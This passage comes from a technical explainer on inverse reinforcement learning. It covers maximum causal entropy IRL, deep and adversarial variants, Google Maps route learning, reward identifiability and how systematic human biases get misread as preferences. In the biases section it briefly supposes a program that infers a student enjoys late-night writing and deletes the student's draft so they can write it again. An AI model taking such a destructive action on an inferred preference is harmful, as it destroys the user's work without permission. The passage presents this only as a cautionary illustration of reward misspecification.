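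They compared this model with Markov models, which count what drivers did at each junction in the past. Some of these models also take account of the last few roads or the destination. This is behavioural cloning in its simplest form. On 55,725 decisions at junctions that offered a real choice, the results were:

| Model | Correct turns |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% |
| Best counting model | 86.2% |
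| Learned reward, without traffic or time features | 91.0% |
| Learned reward, with them | 93.2% |

The differences were larger for whole routes. The learned reward matched at least 90% of the distance on 61.0% of trips, compared with 44.0% for the fastest route and 30.1% for the best counting model. Small errors at junctions add up over a route. If errors were independent, a model that was right at 86% of junctions would get ten turns in a row right on 22% of trips, compared with 48% for a model that was right at 93%.

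The counting models also had too little data for each situation. Including the destination added relevant information but split the recorded decisions into smaller groups. Without the destination, a counting model predicted 85.8% of turns correctly. When the researchers divided the map into four million possible destination cells, its accuracy fell to 59.3%. A learned reward doesn't have this problem, because the same weights apply to every destination.

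These results favour learning a reward over counting past turns, but counting is a weak form of imitation because counts from one junction don't help predict turns at another. A behavioural cloning model that used the features of each road could also generalise, but the study did not test one.

The share of trips matched rose from 53.0% in the first taxi study to 61.0% in this one. The gain can't all be attributed to better features, since the later model also trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%. The turn predictions are a cleaner test of the features, and the traffic and time features reduced the error rate on those predictions from 9.0% to 6.8%.

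The same model can guess where a driver is going. Suppose the driver has travelled from A to B. For each possible destination d, let V_d(x) be the soft value of a trip from x to d. By Bayes' theorem,

P(d | route so far) ∝ P(d) exp(V_d(B) − V_d(A)).

The model uses the learned reward to predict a driver's destination partway through a trip. It gives a destination a higher probability if the driver has made progress towards it. After a tenth of the trip, its guess was off by 6.7 km on average, compared with 7.7 km for Predestination, a system that assumes drivers head efficiently towards their goal. The model was also slightly better near the end of the trip, but Predestination was as good or slightly better when drivers had covered 60% to 80% of the route.

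Road networks suit this method well because the map supplies the dynamics and drivers have clear goals. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, also applies it to a less clear-cut case, the time-use diaries of 12,248 Americans. Their model needed 118.3 bits to encode a day of activities, compared with 122.6 for a simple Markov model (fewer bits mean better predictions). The gain is small, and it may come from the extra information their model had about age, gender and the time of day. They called the experiment preliminary.

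### Three simulated tests from 2010

The 2010 paper that introduced MCEIRL used simulated demonstrators in all three experiments. In one of them, Ziebart and colleagues measured true reward. They took a controller optimal for hovering a simulated helicopter, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. The features were squares and products of the helicopter's state and control variables, so the learned reward was quadratic in those variables.

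One comparison of MCEIRL with maximum margin planning computed the best controller for each learned reward and scored it on the original reward. Maximum margin planning did badly because no reward made the imperfect demonstration flights optimal. The MCEIRL controller did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better.

Ziebart and colleagues attribute this to the quadratic reward. With such a reward, the fitted policy is the best controller for the learned reward, with random noise added to its controls. The policy matches the demonstrators' average squares and products, so it earns the same true reward as they do. Removing the noise leaves the helicopter's average path unchanged and makes it stray less from that path, so the true reward cannot fall if it penalises squared deviations.

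Most problems lack this guarantee. Suppose the travellers in the two-route example actually preferred the hazard but took the safe route nine times in ten out of habit. A machine that acted on the learned weights would take the safe route every time and, by the travellers' own preferences, do worse than they did.

The other two experiments measured prediction. In one, the three-agent pursuit game, MCEIRL predicted better than the ordinary-entropy model. The game is harder than a single-agent problem because each agent's best move depends on what the others will do. For example, an agent being chased sometimes helped its pursuer corner a more attractive target. Fitting all three rewards together is not a convex problem, so the researchers updated one agent at a time while holding the others fixed, which may not find the best overall fit.

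In the third experiment, a mechanic had to get a car to start without knowing which part had failed. At each step the mechanic could test or repair a part. The three features were each action's cost to the owner, its profit for the mechanic and the time it took. An honest mechanic would try to keep the owner's bill low, while a less ethical one might maximise profit.

Ziebart and colleagues produced the recordings by adding normally distributed noise to each action's optimal value and taking the action with the highest total. This differs slightly from MCEIRL's choice rule, which corresponds to Gumbel noise. MCEIRL still predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model that counted past actions, even with a tenth of the training data. Its error rate soon reached the lowest level that the noise allowed.

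### When a linear reward cannot fit

In the taxi and helicopter studies, the researchers knew enough to choose useful features. *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for the imitation software library, shows what happens with poor ones. Its environment, CliffWorld, is a grid seven squares wide and four high. The highest reward is in the top right corner, and a wind blows the agent upwards with probability 0.3 at every step. The only features are a square's horizontal and vertical coordinates.

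A linear reward in two coordinates is a tilted plane. One step to the right changes it by the same amount everywhere on the grid, so it cannot jump at one particular square. A neural network with a single hidden layer can represent such jumps. The tutorial compares the true reward earned by the resulting policies over 128 episodes of 40 steps:

| Policy | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Expert | 325.1 |
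| Linear reward, fitted to the expert's exact visit frequencies | 115.9 |
| Neural network, fitted to the same frequencies | 324.8 |
| Neural network, fitted to ten recorded episodes | 325.7 |

The differences between the expert and the two networks are within sampling error. More data would not help the linear reward, because it was already trained on the expert's exact frequencies.

The choice of features caused the failure. A separate marker for each of the 28 squares could represent the true reward exactly, but this would be impractical on a large map. With a neural network, nobody has to choose the features by hand, because the network builds its own from the raw inputs.

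Agents acting on the networks' learned rewards earned nearly all the available reward, even though the networks did not recover the true reward function. The network fitted to ten episodes gave the squares just below the top row almost the same reward as the top row itself. This mistake did no harm in CliffWorld because the wind soon carries the agent up. Without the wind, an agent acting on the learned reward could stop one row too low.

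*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) showed how to train a neural network to compute the reward. In each round, the network computes a reward for every state, and a backward and forward pass then predicts how often the demonstrator would visit each state. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, uses the difference between the recorded and predicted visits to adjust the network's weights.

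The researchers tested the method on grids where every square is red or blue. A square's true reward depends on the nine squares in its neighbourhood, including itself. It is positive if exactly four are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A linear reward that counts each blue square equally can only rise or fall steadily with their number, so it cannot represent this rule. The demonstrators took random actions 30% of the time and optimal actions otherwise. The researchers scored each method by how much true reward a machine would lose by acting on the learned reward, both on the training map and on new random maps. The network lost less than the linear model and less than a method based on Gaussian processes, another flexible way to fit a function.

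On an easier benchmark, the Gaussian-process method needed fewer demonstrations than the network, which caught up as the number grew. The network also needed more data when it had to learn spatial features from raw maps. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) applies the same approach to docking a vessel. One part of its network extracts features, and another combines them with the vessel's motion to produce a reward map.

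A non-linear reward loses a guarantee. As Gleave and Toyer point out, the fit no longer has its justification from maximum entropy and feature matching, although it seems to work well in practice. The gradient is now

Σ_t Σ_{s,a} [ν_t^D(s, a) − ν_t(s, a)] ∇r_θ(s, a),

where ν_t^D and ν_t are the recorded and predicted frequencies of each state and action. For a linear reward, ∇r_θ is the fixed list of features φ, so a zero gradient means that the features match and the guarantee on returns holds. For a network, ∇r_θ changes as the network learns. A zero gradient then says little about other possible rewards, and the fit can also stop at a local optimum.

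A very flexible network may make the policy take each action in each state as often as the demonstrator did. The policy would then earn as much as the demonstrator under every reward function of the state and action, a stronger guarantee than in the linear case. But with few recordings, the network would be fitting both the demonstrator's choices and chance outcomes.

### Learning without a table of the dynamics

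Wulfmeier and colleagues still needed a table of the dynamics for every state and action, and no such table exists for a robot arm pouring almonds into a cup. Two later methods replace the exact calculation with trial runs, in which a policy acts in the environment and the program observes the results.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, started from MaxEnt IRL's trajectory model, p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z. Here r(τ) is a trajectory's total reward, and Z is the normalising constant, the sum of exp(r(τ)) over all possible trajectories. Instead of computing Z with a backward pass, Guided Cost Learning estimates it from M sampled trajectories:

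Z ≈ (1/M) Σ_j exp(r(τ_j)) / q(τ_j),

where q(τ) is the probability of sampling trajectory τ. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the program samples some trajectories more often than others.

The estimate is useful only if the samples include the trajectories that contribute most to Z. If one motion in a million places the dish in the rack, a hundred random motions will almost certainly miss it. Guided Cost Learning therefore uses reinforcement learning after each reward update to move the sampling policy towards higher reward, and the new trial runs improve the next estimate of Z.

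Finn and colleagues tested the method on a real robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations for each task. They compared it with an earlier method that samples from a fixed distribution.

| Task and form of reward | Earlier method | Guided Cost Learning | New policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish in a rack, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
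| Pouring almonds, quadratic reward | 0% | 0% | – |

The quadratic reward, which has the standard form because it is linear in the squares and products of its inputs, failed completely at pouring. Writing a reward by hand was no easier. The researchers' attempt for the dish task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

The last column is the most important for judging the reward itself. When Finn and colleagues froze the learned pouring reward and trained a new policy on it, the success rate fell from 84.7% to 34%. They concluded that the reward explained the demonstrations only near the motions the robot had sampled, and suggested keeping the policy and discarding the reward for such tasks. That is enough if the robot only has to pour almonds, but it gives up the main advantage of learning a reward, which is reusing it in new situations.

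Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided estimating Z. Their method, Adversarial IRL, trains a classifier to tell the demonstrators' actions from those of a policy, while the policy learns to fool the classifier. The classifier gives the probability that an action came from a demonstrator as

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)],

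where f is a learned function and π is the current policy. The policy's reward for an action is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s, a) − log π(a | s). On average, this is f plus the entropy of the policy's choice, the quantity that MCEIRL's demonstrator maximises.

At the first step of the two-route example, the demonstrators take the safe route with probability 0.9. Suppose the policy currently takes it with probability 0.5.

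| Action | Best value of D | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Shortcut | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 | −1.61 |

The policy receives more reward on the safe route, so it takes that route more often. Once it does so nine times in ten, D is 0.5 for both actions, and the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's actions from the demonstrators'. Then f is log 0.9 for the safe route and log 0.1 for the shortcut. The difference is log 9, or 2.20, which matches the difference in value from the exact fit.

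The method works without known dynamics because the calculation never uses the probability that the shortcut leads to the hazard. But for the same reason, f doesn't measure how bad the hazard is. If someone removed the hazard, f would still be 2.20 higher for the safe route.

To address this, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward that depends only on the state and a separate term for the values of states. They proved that the reward part equals the true reward, up to a constant, if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the states are suitably connected. In simulated control tasks, they compared the method with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy against a similar classifier but is not designed to recover a reward. The two performed about equally well in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded.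 When the researchers changed the dynamics, the learned reward still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while GAIL failed.

The methods make different assumptions about the dynamics:

| Method | Form of reward | Needs known dynamics? | Needs deterministic dynamics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MCEIRL | Linear | Yes | No |
| Maximum Entropy Deep IRL | Neural network | Yes | No |
| Guided Cost Learning | Neural network | No | Yes |
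| Adversarial IRL | Neural network | No | For its main guarantees |

Maximum Entropy Deep IRL can handle uncertain outcomes, although its name omits "causal", because its backward pass takes an ordinary average over next states, as MCEIRL's does. Guided Cost Learning shares the trajectory model's flaw of treating lucky outcomes as something an agent can choose. Gleave and Toyer note that Adversarial IRL can start from causal entropy, but many of its key results hold only in deterministic environments.

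High scores on simulated benchmarks can also be misleading. In many of these benchmarks, an episode ends early if the robot falls over. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that a simulated hopping robot can learn to move with apparent competence from a constant positive reward that lasts until the episode ends. Some programs force the learned reward to be positive throughout, so they can do well on such a task regardless of what they have learned. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing methods on episodes of fixed length.

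### Routes for Google Maps

In route planning, the road map already gives the dynamics, so the difficulty is the size of the network. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used 110 million training routes on a road network with 200 million states. They described it as the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting at the time.

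A practical reason to learn a reward instead of copying actions is that the best turn at a junction depends on the destination. A table of actions would need a separate entry for every pair of road segment and destination, about 4 × 10¹⁶ pairs. A reward needs only one number per permitted move from one segment to the next. Google can compute these numbers in advance, store them, and use a fast search to find the best route for each request.

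Training still takes a lot of computation because values also depend on the destination. The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They also simplified the road graph, for example by merging a segment that has only one exit with the segment after it. This made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy.

Their main algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, uses the soft recursion only for the next H steps. Beyond that, it assumes the driver takes the best route, which an ordinary shortest-path search can find quickly. With H = 0 the algorithm is a version of maximum margin planning, with H = 1 it is Bayesian IRL, and with no limit on H it is MaxEnt IRL. H = 10 gave the best results and trained 70% faster than MaxEnt IRL. The researchers suggest that people may plan in a similar way, comparing many options nearby and simplifying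 the rest of the journey.

MaxEnt IRL also had a numerical problem because, without a fixed horizon, the soft value sums over infinitely many routes, including those that go round in circles. Suppose two loops lead back to the same junction, each with a total reward of −c. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n loops, each with weight e^(−cn), so the sum is finite only if c is greater than log 2, about 0.69. When rewards came too close to zero during training, the calculation stopped converging. Careful choices of starting values and step sizes limited the problem, and a finite horizon H avoids it.

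Barnes and colleagues first compared methods in nine metropolitan areas. The table gives their driving results, where a match means the predicted route was exactly the one the driver took.

| Method and form of reward | Exact matches | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | – |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | – |
| MaxEnt IRL, linear | 45.2% | 4.44 |
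| MaxEnt IRL, neural network | 45.4% | 3.73 |
| MaxEnt IRL, one weight per road link | 49.2% | 26.75 |
| MaxEnt IRL, network and one weight per link | 50.1% | 2.89 |
| Receding Horizon, network and one weight per link | 50.3% | 2.88 |

Most of the improvement came from the form of the reward. Replacing the linear reward with a neural network added only 0.2 percentage points, while giving each link its own weight added 4. Changing the algorithm from MaxEnt IRL to Receding Horizon Inverse Planning added another 0.2, though the new algorithm's clearer advantage is speed. The researchers called this 0.2-point difference significant, but they used a p-value threshold of 0.122, much looser than the usual 0.05.

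The last column shows that a model can be better at picking the best route but worse at predicting probabilities. The model with one weight per link and no network matched more routes exactly than the linear one, but its log-likelihood was far worse because it gave some of the drivers' actual routes extremely low probabilities. Adding the network corrected this.

The final worldwide model had 360 million parameters and took the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing time on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over many machines. It matched 49.6% of driving routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties, a reported relative gain of 15.9%, or about 7 percentage points. For mopeds and other two-wheelers the relative gain was 24.1%, but this result comes from the test areas because worldwide data were not available.

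These figures measure agreement with the routes people took while navigating with Google Maps. Some people were presumably following its suggestions, so a match is not always evidence of a driver's own preference. The study did not report whether drivers were happier with the new routes.

Some of the learned weights clearly do not describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The hand-tuned penalties therefore produced a route with a long detour along a narrow road. Drivers went through the gate anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch, which cancelled the penalty.

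## Is the learned reward the one the demonstrator had?

MCEIRL may not find the demonstrator's reward, even with unlimited demonstrations and a correct model of how the demonstrator chooses. Unlimited demonstrations determine the policy in every state the demonstrator can reach, but many rewards lead to the same policy. A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited demonstrations would determine it, usually up to an additive constant.

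Identifiability matters most when circumstances change. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) compare the problem with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that rules fitted to people's past behaviour can fail after a change in government policy, because people adapt to it. To predict how they will adapt, we need to know what they want.

### All the rewards that fit a policy

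Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards produce a given policy. Take an infinite horizon with a discount factor γ below 1. In the soft Bellman recursion, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Combining the two gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The demonstrations supply the first term, but nobody observes V. The theorem is that any function V will do. To check this, choose any V, define r by the formula, and put both into the recursion. The value of action a is then

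r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] = log π(a | s) + V(s).

The action probabilities sum to 1, so the log-sum-exp of these values over all actions is V(s). The recursion has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the V we chose is the soft value for this reward, and the policy is exp(Q − V) = π.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The four action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy contains only 300 independent numbers. It leaves 100 undetermined, which correspond to the values V(s), one for each state. This happens because a choice depends on the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and the record shows only the effect of the sum. For example, a driver may take the motorway because they enjoy motorways or because they like where this one leads.

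With a finite horizon, the same formula holds at each time step, with V_T = 0, but the reward it gives may change from one step to the next. Requiring the same reward at every step rules out many of the candidates.

The policy does fix the scale of the reward once we have set the temperature to 1.

### Potential shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward without changing the optimal policy. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and add

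γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. This is *potential shaping*. It works like a deposit: the agent receives a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole trajectory, the bonuses and repayments cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which the agent's choices cannot affect. Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping leaves the soft policy unchanged too.

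The rewards in the theorem of Cao and colleagues differ only by potential shaping. If r fits the policy with soft value V, then r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) fits it with soft value V − Φ. MCEIRL's reward depends only on the state and action, so it contains the average potential of the next state instead of the potential of the state that actually follows. Shaping by this average preserves the policy only under the dynamics used to calculate it, whereas shaping by the potential of the actual next state preserves the policy under any dynamics.

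*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to rewards that can also depend on the next state. In addition to the ambiguity from shaping, the policy then doesn't determine how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, because only the average affects the choice. Recorded trajectories also provide no information about the reward in unreachable states.

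### The reward that only copies

The simplest choice in the formula is V = 0 everywhere, which gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s).

This reward fits every policy that gives all actions a positive probability. Adversarial IRL also finds this reward as its function f at the optimum if f is unrestricted.

If we use this reward in an environment with the same states and actions but different dynamics, the future is still worth zero in every state, so the soft recursion returns the policy π again. Learning this reward and planning with it is therefore the same as behavioural cloning.

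Other unrestricted rewards do change their predictions when the dynamics change, but the record gives no reason to trust one over another. In the two-route example, let x be the soft value we choose for the goal and y the one we choose for the hazard. The formula then sets the rewards so that 90% of travellers take the safe route, whatever x and y are. Now suppose that the shortcut leads to the hazard with probability q instead of 1/2. The log-odds of choosing the safe route become

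log 9 + (q − ½)(x − y).

If repairs to the shortcut reduce the risk to 10%, the predictions are:

| x − y | Safe route, original shortcut | Safe route, repaired shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| −4.39 | 0.900 | 0.981 |
| 0 (the reward log π) | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 4.39 | 0.900 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.142 |

The features φ_g and φ_h select the third row. They make the reward depend only on how the journey ends, not on the route, so the whole preference for the safe route must come from the difference between the two endings. The prediction relies on this assumption, which cannot be confirmed from the recordings. If the travellers avoided the shortcut because it was muddy, repairing the hazard would not lead them to take it.

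### The stay-at-home option

Even with these features, the record determines only the difference θ_g − θ_h = 4.39, so (4.39, 0), (2.20, −2.20) and (0, −4.39) fit equally well. Adding the same amount to both weights, a case of potential shaping, leaves the fit unchanged because every traveller finishes exactly once and so receives the extra amount whichever route they take.

Now give the travellers a third option at the start, staying at home, with both features equal to zero. Its value is 0, and the three sets of weights lead to different predictions:

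| Weights (θ_g, θ_h) | Safe route | Shortcut | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.39, 0) | 0.890 | 0.099 | 0.011 |
| (2.20, −2.20) | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| (0, −4.39) | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.474 |

Under the first weights, travelling is much better than staying at home, and even the hazard is no worse than staying. Under the last weights, staying at home is as good as reaching the goal. With weights of (−4.39, −8.79), which also fit the original record, 98.6% of people would stay at home. In every case, nine in ten of those who travel choose the safe route.

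Gradient ascent reaches the middle weights only because it starts from (0, 0). A very small penalty on the squared weights would also favour the middle weights, since they have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that fit. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights would not separate the three, since those values add up to 4.39 in each case. Neither the starting point nor the choice of penalty is evidence about whether people would rather stay at home.

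Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a general test for this kind of ambiguity. A change in the reward leaves the demonstrator's behaviour the same exactly when, if the change were the only reward, all the actions available at any given point would be equally good. For a linear reward, the test is whether some combination of features has an expected total that no choice can alter. For example, if a courier has to make ten deliveries on every shift, the courier's routes cannot reveal the weight on deliveries.

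### What would single out one reward?

One solution is to observe the same preferences in a second environment. If some travellers could stay at home and the recordings showed nine safe journeys for every person who stayed, then θ_g would be log 9, or 2.20, and θ_h would be −2.20.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for unrestricted rewards. Each environment has its own policy and soft value, but the reward is the same, so

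log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

Each state-action pair gives one equation, and each state adds two unknowns, so 100 states and 4 actions give 400 equations for 200 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. Two demonstrators in the same environment can also be enough if their discount factors differ, because they weight future rewards differently.

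*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test of whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward. For each action a, the test places I − γ₁P_a¹ and I − γ₂P_a² side by side, where P_a¹ and P_a² are the action's transition matrices in the two environments, then stacks the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. All 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions passed. On a grid of 100 squares, changing the probability of a random move from 20% to 40% was enough to pass.

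Passing the test does not guarantee an accurate estimate from limited data. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. Suppose we use a second shortcut to find x − y in the two-route example. If its risk is 45%, compared with 50% for the first shortcut, an error of 0.1 in the change in log-odds becomes an error of 2 in x − y. If the second shortcut has no risk, the same error becomes 0.2.

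We can't identify some rewards, however many environments we observe the demonstrator in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with a variable that changes independently of the demonstrator, such as the weather. A farmer may love sunny days, but because no decision on the farm affects the weather, we can't infer the strength of that preference from the farmer's decisions.

Restricting the form of the reward can help identify it when adding environments does not. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. With 400 states and two environments, identifying an unrestricted reward required the matrix to have rank 799, but its rank was only 552. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. With this assumption, the model passed the corresponding test for linear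 rewards, and they recovered the three weights exactly.

Another restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. Gleave and Toyer explain the condition for deterministic dynamics. Two rewards r(s) and r′(s) that produce the same policy must satisfy

r′(s) − r(s) = γf(s′) − f(s)

for some function f. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so f must be equal in all the states that can follow s. If such links connect every state to every other, f is constant and so is the difference between the rewards.

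On a chessboard where every move leads to a neighbouring square, the links connect only squares of the same colour. We can therefore add c to the reward on every white square and subtract c/γ on every black one without affecting behaviour. Allowing the agent to stay where it is connects the two colours. Adversarial IRL uses this result to recover state-only rewards. Cao and colleagues found that the result's original statement was imprecise about the available actions. They extended a corrected version to actions with uncertain outcomes, provided there are enough sufficiently different actions.

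A fixed horizon can also help identify the reward if the reward function is the same at every step. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse deterministic dynamics, where the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Unlimited data therefore reveal the difference in total reward between any two trajectories from the same starting state. Finding the reward of each step from these differences means solving a system of linear equations.

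Kim and colleagues show that if the agent can get from any state and action to any other, the reward can be recovered up to a constant over a long enough horizon exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. On the chessboard without a stay option, every loop has an even length, so the condition fails. Adding an option to stand still creates a loop of length 1, so the condition holds. Kim and colleagues advise neuroscientists who want to infer what mice value in a maze to let the mice stay still. In the two-route example, letting the traveller wait at the end does not make the reward recoverable up to a constant, because the traveller can never return to the start.

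When outcomes are random, demonstrations can fail to reveal even the differences in total reward between trajectories. In a counterexample by Kim and colleagues, every action leads to a state chosen uniformly at random. If the reward depends only on the state, the demonstrator chooses all actions equally often, however much the states differ in reward.

### Does the reward transfer to new environments?

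A reward can predict behaviour correctly in a new environment without being fully identified. Suppose we have seen travellers use the original shortcut and the repaired one. With an unrestricted reward, we can work out x − y but not x + y. Knowing x − y is enough to predict their choices at any other level of risk, because the log-odds depend only on this difference.

Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the first two environments leads to the right policy in a third if and only if observing a demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. The agent cannot influence the wind, so the full reward is never identifiable. But after demonstrations under four different distributions of wind, further demonstrations did not narrow down the reward, and the learned reward produced the right policy under a new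 distribution.

We can learn much less about the reward from a single environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward may depend on the next state, a reward that fits one environment can take any average value in another, for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two. Their result does not fully apply to rewards of the form r(s, a), but the table for the repaired shortcut shows that these can also fail badly. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for transfer to a specified new environment, but only if the original data cover the situations that matter there.

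*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss in a new environment for linear rewards. The bound has two parts. The first shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second depends on the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but affected no choice in the training environments, and more demonstrations from those environments cannot reduce it.

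They tested this on small random decision problems with 20 states and 5 actions, using simulated demonstrators that followed the exponential rule exactly. After 100 demonstrations, they measured each method's worst loss over 1,000 new environments, counting both true reward and entropy. They used two kinds of training set, each with ten environments: one where rewards transferred poorly between every pair of environments, and one where some pairs were much more alike than others.

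| Method | Worst loss × 100, all pairs different | Worst loss × 100, mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Learned reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Learned reward, ten environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |

A reward learned in one environment did slightly worse than copying the demonstrator's actions. Learning from ten environments greatly reduced the loss in the first case but hardly helped in the second. Actively choosing the environments reduced the loss in the second case to 12.63.

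These results count against the general claim that a learned reward transfers better than a copied policy. They do not show that a reward built from well-chosen features would transfer as badly, because the features in the experiment were just markers for states and actions and encoded no knowledge of what the demonstrator might care about. Fu and colleagues saw good transfer from a single environment in their control tasks, but they had restricted the reward to depend only on the state.

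### When is the ambiguity harmless?

Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity unproblematic when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. This holds when a machine acts in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so all the rewards that fit rank the policies the same way, and a machine that maximises any of them gets the same true reward.

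Adding a constant to the reward at every step is also harmless when all episodes have the same length. If the agent can end an episode early, a positive constant gives it a reason to prolong the episode, and a negative one gives it a reason to end it sooner.

The ambiguity is also harmless when someone adds a known amount to the reward and doesn't change the dynamics. Suppose a toll lowers the reward of the safe route by 1. The log-odds of choosing it fall from 2.20 to 1.20, so its share falls from 90% to 76.8%. Every reward that fits the original record gives this prediction, including log π. Rolland and colleagues use a tax on financial trades as an example of a change whose effects we can predict only if we know investors' preferences. In this model, any reward that fits would be enough, as long as we can convert the tax into units of reward and the tax doesn't change how prices move.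 If prices do respond, the dynamics change, and rewards that fit the same record can give different predictions.

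## What happens when people do not choose as the model assumes?

The identifiability results all assume that the demonstrator follows the model's choice rule and knows the dynamics, but people often do neither. Random mistakes do limited harm because the model allows for them and they change only the scale of the learned weights.

Systematic errors push a person's choices in the same direction every time. MCEIRL can explain this pattern only through the reward, so it treats the error as a preference. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The likely cause is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A program that assumed that people make no such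 errors might infer that the student likes losing sleep over a deadline. If it inferred that the student enjoyed writing late at night, it might even delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

### A mistaken belief about the shortcut

Suppose the recorded travellers in the two-route example believe that the shortcut leads to the hazard with probability 1/4, when the true probability is 1/2. Otherwise they choose exactly as MCEIRL assumes. To them the shortcut is worth ¾θ_g + ¼θ_h, so the safe route is better by ¼(θ_g − θ_h). They take it nine times in ten, which means that

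¼(θ_g − θ_h) = log 9, so θ_g − θ_h = 4 log 9 = 8.79.

MCEIRL uses the true probability. It solves ½(θ_g − θ_h) = log 9 and infers 4.39, half the true difference.

| Probability of the hazard, as the travellers believe it | True θ_g − θ_h | Inferred θ_g − θ_h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 21.97 | 4.39 |
| 0.25 | 8.79 | 4.39 |
| 0.50 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| 0.75 | 2.93 | 4.39 |

The mistake does not show in the fit, because in every row the fitted policy takes the safe route 90% of the time and matches the recorded averages exactly. More data reduces the sampling error but not the error of 4.39 from the mistaken belief.

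Whether the error matters depends on how the learned reward is used. Suppose a toll lowers the reward of the safe route by 3. MCEIRL correctly predicts that 31% of travellers will still take it, because they continue to act on their mistaken belief. But if a machine chooses for them using the learned weights and the true risk, it calculates the safe route's value relative to the shortcut as 2.20 − 3 = −0.80, and takes the shortcut. Under the travellers' real weights, the safe route is still better, by 4.39 − 3 = 1.39.

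The forecast also fails if someone corrects the travellers' belief. If the authorities put up a sign showing the true risk, 98.8% of these travellers would take the safe route, but MCEIRL would predict that the share stays at 90%.

An analyst who knew that the travellers believed the risk was 1/4 could use that value in the recursion and recover 8.79. Without that knowledge, even a method that estimates beliefs and rewards together could not separate them here, because the record determines only the product of the believed risk and the difference in weights.

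### Can behaviour alone separate preferences from biases?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function paired with a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They then ask which pairs would produce a given policy, supposing that we know the policy perfectly.

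Every reward function is compatible with the observed policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Watching the person in more environments can help when the planner is known, but it does not help here, because a planner can ignore the reward in those environments too.

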